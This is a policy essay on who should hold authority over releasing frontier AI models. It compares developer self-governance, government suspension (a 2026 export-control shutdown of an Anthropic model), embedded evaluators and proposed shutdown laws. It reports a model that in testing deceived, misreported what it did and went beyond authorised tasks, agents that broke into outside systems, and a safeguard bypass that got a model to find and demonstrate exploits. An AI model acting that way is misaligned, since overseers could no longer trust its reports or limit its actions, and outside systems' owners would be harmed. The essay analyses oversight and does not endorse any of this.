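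Khan thinks disclosure and liability together would work for most of the framework but are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. A backlog would also weaken the scheme, as it would Gottheimer's bill. She suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She credits OpenAI with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its users. She considers this a legitimate liberal value, though one that does reduce safety. The blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined and would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests.

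Anthropic's proposal is closer to the view that officials should decide. Khan notes that on 10 June the company published a framework, modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Two days later, the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market by other means.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's staff, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak,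 a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Amazon's researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on 11 June. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic says they gave it 90 minutes to comply.

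On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

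Lutnick was using export law, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, which the department has done fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Lutnick's letter came only ten days after the executive order with its clause against mandatory licensing, yet Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the effect as a licensing regime that could reach other AI companies.

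#### The government's reasons and its critics

Fortune (2026) reported that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They saw Amazon's findings as "proof" of a national security problem, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association that also relays Politico's account. An unnamed White House official claimed that the NSA had verified the findings, but the claim was reported by We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, and is hard to weigh. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which he said had damaged the government's trust. Another told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

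Officials may have had a further reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, based on a single anonymous person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain a rule about foreign nationals better than worry about one bypass would, since an American criminal could use the bypass just as easily. If the report is right, much of the public argument about the bypass missed the point.

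Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a rival's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and did not work for Anthropic, had read Amazon's report and said its findings should never have triggered an export control. The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight* relays an Associated Press report that more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the administration to ease the restrictions because the models could help defenders.

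Some critics of the decision still wanted the government to have the power to make it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denies that there was any jailbreak, but thinks the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for good reason and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. In its statement, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is statutory, transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but says this action met none of those conditions.

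#### The reversal

Lutnick began easing the controls on 26 June, when he told Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to hunt for security weaknesses and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

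Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he didn't say what standard it had met. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

Anthropic has offered a partial explanation. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the government's own evaluators had little reason to support the shutdown. But the only public account of their view comes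 from Anthropic, whose safeguards they were testing, and Lutnick never explained how he had weighed it.

#### How well accountable officials performed

The episode offers some support for official control. New information arrived two days after launch, too late for a veto over the release, and officials acted on it within about a day. If the bypass had been as dangerous as they believed, that speed could have mattered a great deal. Officials could also consider intelligence about foreign access that private evaluators may never see.

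Accountability is harder to find. Voters and legislators can judge a decision only if they know the reasons for it, and they had to piece those reasons together from anonymous officials, leaks and the company's blog posts. Several people in the talks were White House aides, whom the Senate does not confirm. Just Security, like Sexton, raises the possibility that the administration singled out Anthropic. Without published reasons or a standard that applied to every developer, officials could not easily show otherwise.

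The choice of legal tool also reversed the advantage that Lippert-Rasmussen's argument might give officials. Governments use export controls to regulate what crosses their borders, and Reddie points out that it is unclear what counts as an export when a model stays in the United States but people use it from everywhere. An evaluator with authority over safeguards might have asked Anthropic to fix the one weakness, but Lutnick demanded licences for foreigners, and Americans lost the model as well.

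This shows that putting a cabinet secretary in charge is not enough to satisfy Estlund, whose jury earns its authority by hearing evidence under known rules. It doesn't show that evaluators should have had the decision instead, because a statute could require an official to publish his standard, consult CAISI and give reasons within a fixed time.

Officials also found that they could restrict a deployment without a formal order. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, 2026).

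## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

The argument from expertise can also favour the developer. If whoever knows most about a model's dangers should decide on its release, the developer's staff have a good claim, because they trained the model, watched it for months and built its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, makes a milder argument in a report on third-party assessments. It says outsiders can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply.

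Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, uses "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the stronger view that the company at the frontier sees danger first and should therefore hold unusually strong gatekeeping power. Wang largely accepts this for decisions about what frontier models may be able to do, but warns of "authority without consequence" when the same company also controls how a bank or hospital uses the model, because the customer must answer for the result. The warning also applies to releases, because in the imagined case the developer knows the model best but strangers would suffer most of the harm.

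A developer can also know its model well without knowing how dangerous it is. The Forum reports that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find mistakes, or find that small changes to a prompt alter the result. The engineers who know the model also rarely make the final decision. Executives make it, and they are the ones under pressure to launch. The argument from expertise is therefore a better case for giving the decision to a company's own testers than to its chief executive.

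Developers have a better argument that doesn't depend on expertise. In a free society, people can generally sell what they make without asking permission, and anyone who wants to stop them has to justify doing so. The risk to strangers may be enough justification, but supporters of an outside veto still have to show that the veto would do more good than harm.

### The costs of an outside veto

Evaluators with the power to block deployment can delay a beneficial model. The developer in the imagined case thinks the evaluator's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too high. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is one, and a model that saves 12 lives a year saves a net 11. Each month on hold then means a net loss of almost one life. If reviewers must also clear new versions, they can hold up a repaired model while the public keeps using the flawed one.

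In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) doubts that reviewers would learn much by delaying a release. A drug's chemistry is fixed and researchers can measure its risks, but people can use a language model in an almost unlimited number of ways. Lyons asks how a government could certify a model as safe if developers can't predict when their own models will make things up.

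This objection also weakens Lyons's own appeal to companies' "superior knowledge of their own models", because if nobody can estimate the danger, the developer can't either. The objection is stronger against a power to approve models than against a power to veto them. A reviewer has to conclude that a model is safe enough before approving it, but she can veto it after finding a single serious danger.

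Lyons also argues that licensing protects established companies. A $10 million review would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but a third for a start-up that brings in $30 million. He notes that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring licenses only for the most capable models, since few start-ups can afford to train one. But if the capability threshold is fixed, it will cover more small companies as training gets cheaper.

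### Permission as leverage, and the Chinese example

A government that controls access to the market can ask for other things in return. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, worries that officials who first demand guardrails against cyberweapons could later ask a company why its model disagrees with federal policy. He would keep testing voluntary. His argument is stronger against a White House veto than against one held by an independent evaluator, though whoever appoints the evaluator could gain similar leverage.

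Loesel's example is China, where he says a light registration duty turned into licensing. The Chinese rules mostly support his account. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, required certain online services to file details with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days after they began operating. The regulator then had 30 working days to register a complete filing. In April 2023 it published a draft rule for generative AI that would have required a security assessment before a service opened to the public. The final Interim Measures, which took effect that August, dropped the word "before" and required an assessment and a filing from services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

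Although this was formally still closer to registration than to a licence, companies waited for clearance. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, once it had approval. A technical standard of February 2024 then required applicants to show, among other things, that at least 90% of a sample of their model's answers were acceptable. Violations of "core socialist values" came first on the standard's list of risks.

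China shows how officials can turn registration into an approval power by withholding a registration number. It is weaker evidence that safety reviews drift into censorship, because from the start the Interim Measures required AI-generated content to uphold core socialist values. An American developer could ask a court to confine reviewers to the dangers named in a statute. But a company weeks from a launch may give in rather than sue, and the Fable 5 suspension showed that officials can apply similar pressure without a licensing law.

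### Liability instead of permission

Lyons would instead let developers launch and make them pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and each lawsuit produces information about which capabilities and design choices injure people. Industry standards can then develop from experience. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better and is less likely to protect incumbents.

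Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose that courts would award $10 million for each death, so the disaster in the imagined case would cost $100 billion, but the developer has only $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million (a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20 billion), because it can't lose more than it has. Liability therefore gives it the same incentive as if its model would kill two people on average rather than ten. If victims could trace the attack to the model only half the time, that incentive would fall by half.

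The legal scholar Gabriel Weil tries to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, so that a company pays for the larger risk while it still can. He would also require developers to carry insurance. The punitive damages proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and an engineered epidemic may occur without any.

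Damages also can't bring back the dead. Liability can still save lives by making developers more careful, but how careful they are depends on their own estimate of the risk. Executives who believe the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 will expect to pay one-tenth as much in damages as those who believe it is 1 in 1,000. Liability therefore leaves the decision with the people whose judgement was in doubt. Compulsory insurance would bring in a second opinion, but an insurer that can prevent a launch by refusing cover has something close to a veto.

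### Who decides inside the companies

Leaving the decision with the developer can mean leaving it to one executive or dividing it among several bodies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group may recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the protections. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

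The Safety Advisory Group can only advise, despite its expertise, while the board committee has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. Under terms that OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can't quietly remove this veto as it could a company policy, because state officials hold the company to those terms.

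Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February as version 3.0 and updated in May (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes Risk Reports that explain why it has decided to continue development and deployment, and Wang describes executive approval as a central part of the process. Some decisions rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a company's own model adds to what other models already create. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both also approve these decisions. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors.

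The extra check makes sense because a developer can justify a great deal by counting only the risk it adds. Suppose, in the imagined case, that the rival's equally dangerous model will arrive in three months, after which attackers could use either one. The developer's launch then adds only three months of exposure, which cuts its added risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000. The rival can make the same argument about its own launch, so both companies can truthfully claim to add little risk while the public faces the full risk. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use the Risk Reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

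### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal testing has stopped releases. Lyons points to April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, though no law required it to, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic shared it instead with a small group of companies that could use it to improve their defences.

OpenAI provided a second example on 28 September, when it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that it also went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar"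 on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and try to train out the bad behaviour.

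The testers' findings supported the decision, but none of these reports identifies who made it. Under the published framework, leadership could have rejected a recommendation against release. The company also had commercial reasons to agree with its testers. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems that summer. A harder test would be a model that customers want but that helps a few of them make a pathogen. The company would then bear the cost of withholding the model, while strangers would get most of the benefit.

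### What embedded evaluators may do

The September pledges by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were meant to let outsiders learn what the companies know. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside a large bank because it knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders.

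Before the pledges, companies had much more control over what evaluators could say. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

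Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
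|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto over findings; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
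| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they may interview | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week pilot, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Independent findings for the company and the public |

These arrangements give evaluators an advisory power by contract, strengthened in some cases by a right to publish. None gives them a referral power, a suspensive power or a veto over a release.

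METR's reviews of Anthropic show both the value and the limits of that right. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could see that METR and Anthropic might disagree about whether the models had crossed that threshold. But in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

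Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others speed up AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the study was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. His reason for the redactions is serious, but an evaluator whose only power is to persuade loses much of that power when outsiders can't see her evidence.

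OpenAI's terms have drawn sharper criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams and limits whom they can speak to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI refused to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

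Money can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

### Company review boards

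A developer could go further and give an outside board a say in its releases. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe the choices a company would face about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources, how it makes decisions, and whether those decisions are binding. Their options include overseeing model releases, but they don't argue for a single design.

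Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board to advise it. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools anyway. The company paused the project within days, amid a public outcry, and nine board members resigned.

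The board's formal advice had failed to stop the announcement, but the public dispute may have helped stop the project. Resigning put pressure on Axon, but the members who left could no longer advise it on its next product. They could also object publicly, whereas an evaluator who objects to an unreleased model may be unable to explain why without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the power to order it to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a high share for advice, though the board did the counting itself and counted a clearer help page the same as a major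 policy change.

Meta also kept control of the decisions that mattered most to it. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but couldn't reverse them. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a developer that delays a model can lose months of revenue and its lead over a rival. A model release is therefore more like the decisions on which Meta accepted only advice.

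## The case for splitting the power between evaluators and a second body

Evaluators have a good claim to be believed when they report a danger, but a weaker claim to decide how much danger the public should accept. Officials have a better claim to make that decision, but they can ignore warnings, and the Fable 5 episode showed that they can also act without publishing a standard or giving reasons. Supporters of a split would therefore have evaluators establish whether a model is dangerous. A finding of danger would trigger a procedure, and a body with a public mandate would then make the decision that binds the developer.

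In its basic form, splitting the power lets evaluators refer a deployment to a second body that can block it. The evaluator in the imagined case couldn't stop Monday's launch, but someone who could stop it would have to consider her evidence. Nobody would have to accept her authority over them. She might also warn earlier than she would if she held a veto, because a referral wouldn't affect patients unless the second body agreed with her. If her word alone could take a model away from hospitals, she might wait until she was sure.

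The drawback is that a dangerous model gets through if either body makes a mistake. Suppose evaluators flag 90% of dangerous models and officials block 90% of those. Together they stop 81%, whereas evaluators with a veto would stop 90%. But they also block fewer safe models. If evaluators wrongly flag 20% of safe models and officials uphold 30% of those flags, 6% of safe models are blocked instead of the 20% that a veto would block. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the extra dangerous models would do, and on details that differ a lot between the proposals.

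### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, gives the date as 23 July and describes the bill as the core of their longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan attributed her support to the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities.

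Under the bill, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. The IVO would assess the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including the risks from models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it would do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. A company that withheld access or missed a report could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill lists no penalty for simply declining a fix.

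If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. He can also act without a referral, and he must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement.

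The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. The order lapses within 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary has 30 days to rule. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on fresh findings. The developer can't go to court before a final order, except on constitutional claims.

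If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to state the basis for his action against Anthropic and the conditions for lifting it, and send both to four congressional committees within three days. He could have restricted Fable 5 only until Anthropic fixed one safeguard. The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as suspected Chinese access. The protections are slow. A developer could wait 40 days for a ruling on a provisional order, while the Fable 5 shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The ruling would come from the Secretary who issued the order or a hearing officer he chose.

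The bill does less to prevent the opposite failure, in which the Secretary does nothing. An IVO sends him a referral "for consideration", but he has no deadline and need not explain a refusal. He must tell Congress when he issues an order but not when he declines a referral. State attorneys general can opt in to receive copies of referrals, so he couldn't be sure of keeping one secret, but he could let the launch date pass without answering.

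The bill also partly reverses the proper division of labour. An IVO must judge whether a model's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO therefore has to weigh the patients a model could help against its possible victims, and this is the judgement on which evaluators have the least claim to authority. The Secretary's test for an emergency order doesn't mention benefits, though he may consider them because the bill never requires him to act. Commerce could partly fix this when it sets minimum requirements for assessments, for instance by prescribing how much extra weight a large disaster gets.

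The legal test also doesn't settle how likely or how near a disaster must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The bill doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material, so someone would have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is enough. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could mean that the disaster itself must be close, or only that the risk must exist now or soon. In the second sense, the risk would be imminent from the moment a dangerous model went on sale, even if no attack was likely for a year.

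### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) supported a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Khan's description makes this sound more settled than it was, because Anthropic listed options that lawmakers could combine. A government agency would review developers' published risk reports and an independent evaluator's findings, and look for four violations:

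1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The third violation also matters for an evaluator who has only three weeks with a model, because a developer that rushed her would risk losing permission for its next release. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If neither the evaluator nor the developer found a significant risk, and the paperwork was in order, the agency couldn't act, however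 worried it was. This safeguard would give evaluators more influence than FRONTIER does.

The draft bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers in the autumn would create a narrower power, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt or losses above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. Even if Commerce agreed with them, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit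 how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In early November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft.

The June options included going to court, but also a provisional order that an agency could impose at once and a court could later reverse. The fourth violation in the June document required only a significant risk, not an imminent one. The October draft therefore took the more cautious choice on both points. The Fable 5 shutdown happened between the two documents.

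Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a safeguard against abuse, but that courts should be able to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that ordinary workplace dangers don't include irreversible mistakes. He wants officials to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

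The workplace comparison is stronger than either of them suggests. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger recommends that the Labor Secretary seek a court order. The Secretary can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, workers who may be injured can sue to force the Secretary to do so. FRONTIER has no equivalent, and adding one would do much to stop a Commerce Secretary from failing to act on a referral. Deciding who could sue would be harder, because an engineered disease could threaten anyone.

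Since a judge can act within hours, the draft's main drawback may be the added chance of error rather than delay. If a judge granted 90% of justified requests, the share of dangerous models stopped in the earlier example would fall from 81% to about 73%. If the judge also rejected half of the unjustified requests, the share of safe models stopped would fall from 6% to 3%. This tradeoff is attractive to someone who expects officials to abuse the power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft's emergency power significantly weaker than FRONTIER's. But he allows, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that weakening it might make sense for someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

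It is unclear how much protection the draft would give. According to CNA, the draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, a future Secretary could repeat the Fable 5 order without involving the judge.

### California's proposal

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose new AI safety rules, including a way to shut models down in an emergency. He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations in the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (16 November), have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

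The evaluators' role is more developed than the second body's. Newsom had recently signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The November report proposes compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn state standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

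Under a California proposal, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control of a model. The order would take effect immediately while a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

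California therefore has a court review the order after it is issued, whereas Anthropic's draft has the court review it first. While a judge considers the evidence, the public is exposed to the risk under Anthropic's draft, and users go without the model under California's approach. California would also let the company respond first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as being for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That power suits an attack in progress better than a disputed launch, where nothing has gone wrong yet.

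A shutdown order also has to work. Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies* reports that developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training and disabling autonomous agents, and that independent technical bodies would test the plans regularly. The agencies concede that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable.

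Federal law could break up this division of power, leaving California able to stop a model but without the auditors who would tell it when to do so. FRONTIER would override new state obligations on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, California's main AI safety law, among the statutes FRONTIER targets. FRONTIER's list of overridden subjects does not include emergency shutdowns.

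### The European Union's AI Act

The European version is already law. The AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of experts, chosen by the European Commission for their technical knowledge and independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel may send a reasoned alert to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if the risk isn't imminent.

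The Commission decides what happens next. It can demand documents and evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, though filing a case doesn't suspend the decision.

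Like the Commerce Secretary under FRONTIER, the Commission may act without an alert and doesn't have to act on one. Unlike an IVO, the panel isn't hired by a developer, so it has no contract to lose by raising an alarm, but it also lacks an IVO's continuing view inside one company.

### The four designs side by side

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | California's proposal | EU AI Act |
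|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers | An IVO must refer; the Secretary can also act unprompted | An evaluator must report; Commerce then asks a judge | State officials, informed by IVOs | The scientific panel may alert; the Commission can also act unprompted |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge | State officials | European Commission |
| Legal test | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | Restriction must be necessary and appropriate |
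| Deadline | 72 hours for the IVO; none for the Secretary's first decision | 72 hours for the evaluator | Order takes effect at once; no deadline for deciding | None in the Act for the alert or the decision |
| Default rule | Launch goes ahead unless the Secretary acts | Launch goes ahead unless the judge acts | Launch goes ahead unless the state acts | Launch goes ahead unless the Commission acts |
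| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then court after a final order | A court rules before any suspension | Court review while the order stands | EU courts, with no automatic suspension |

The default rule is the same in all four. If the second body is slow, undecided or on holiday, the developer launches.

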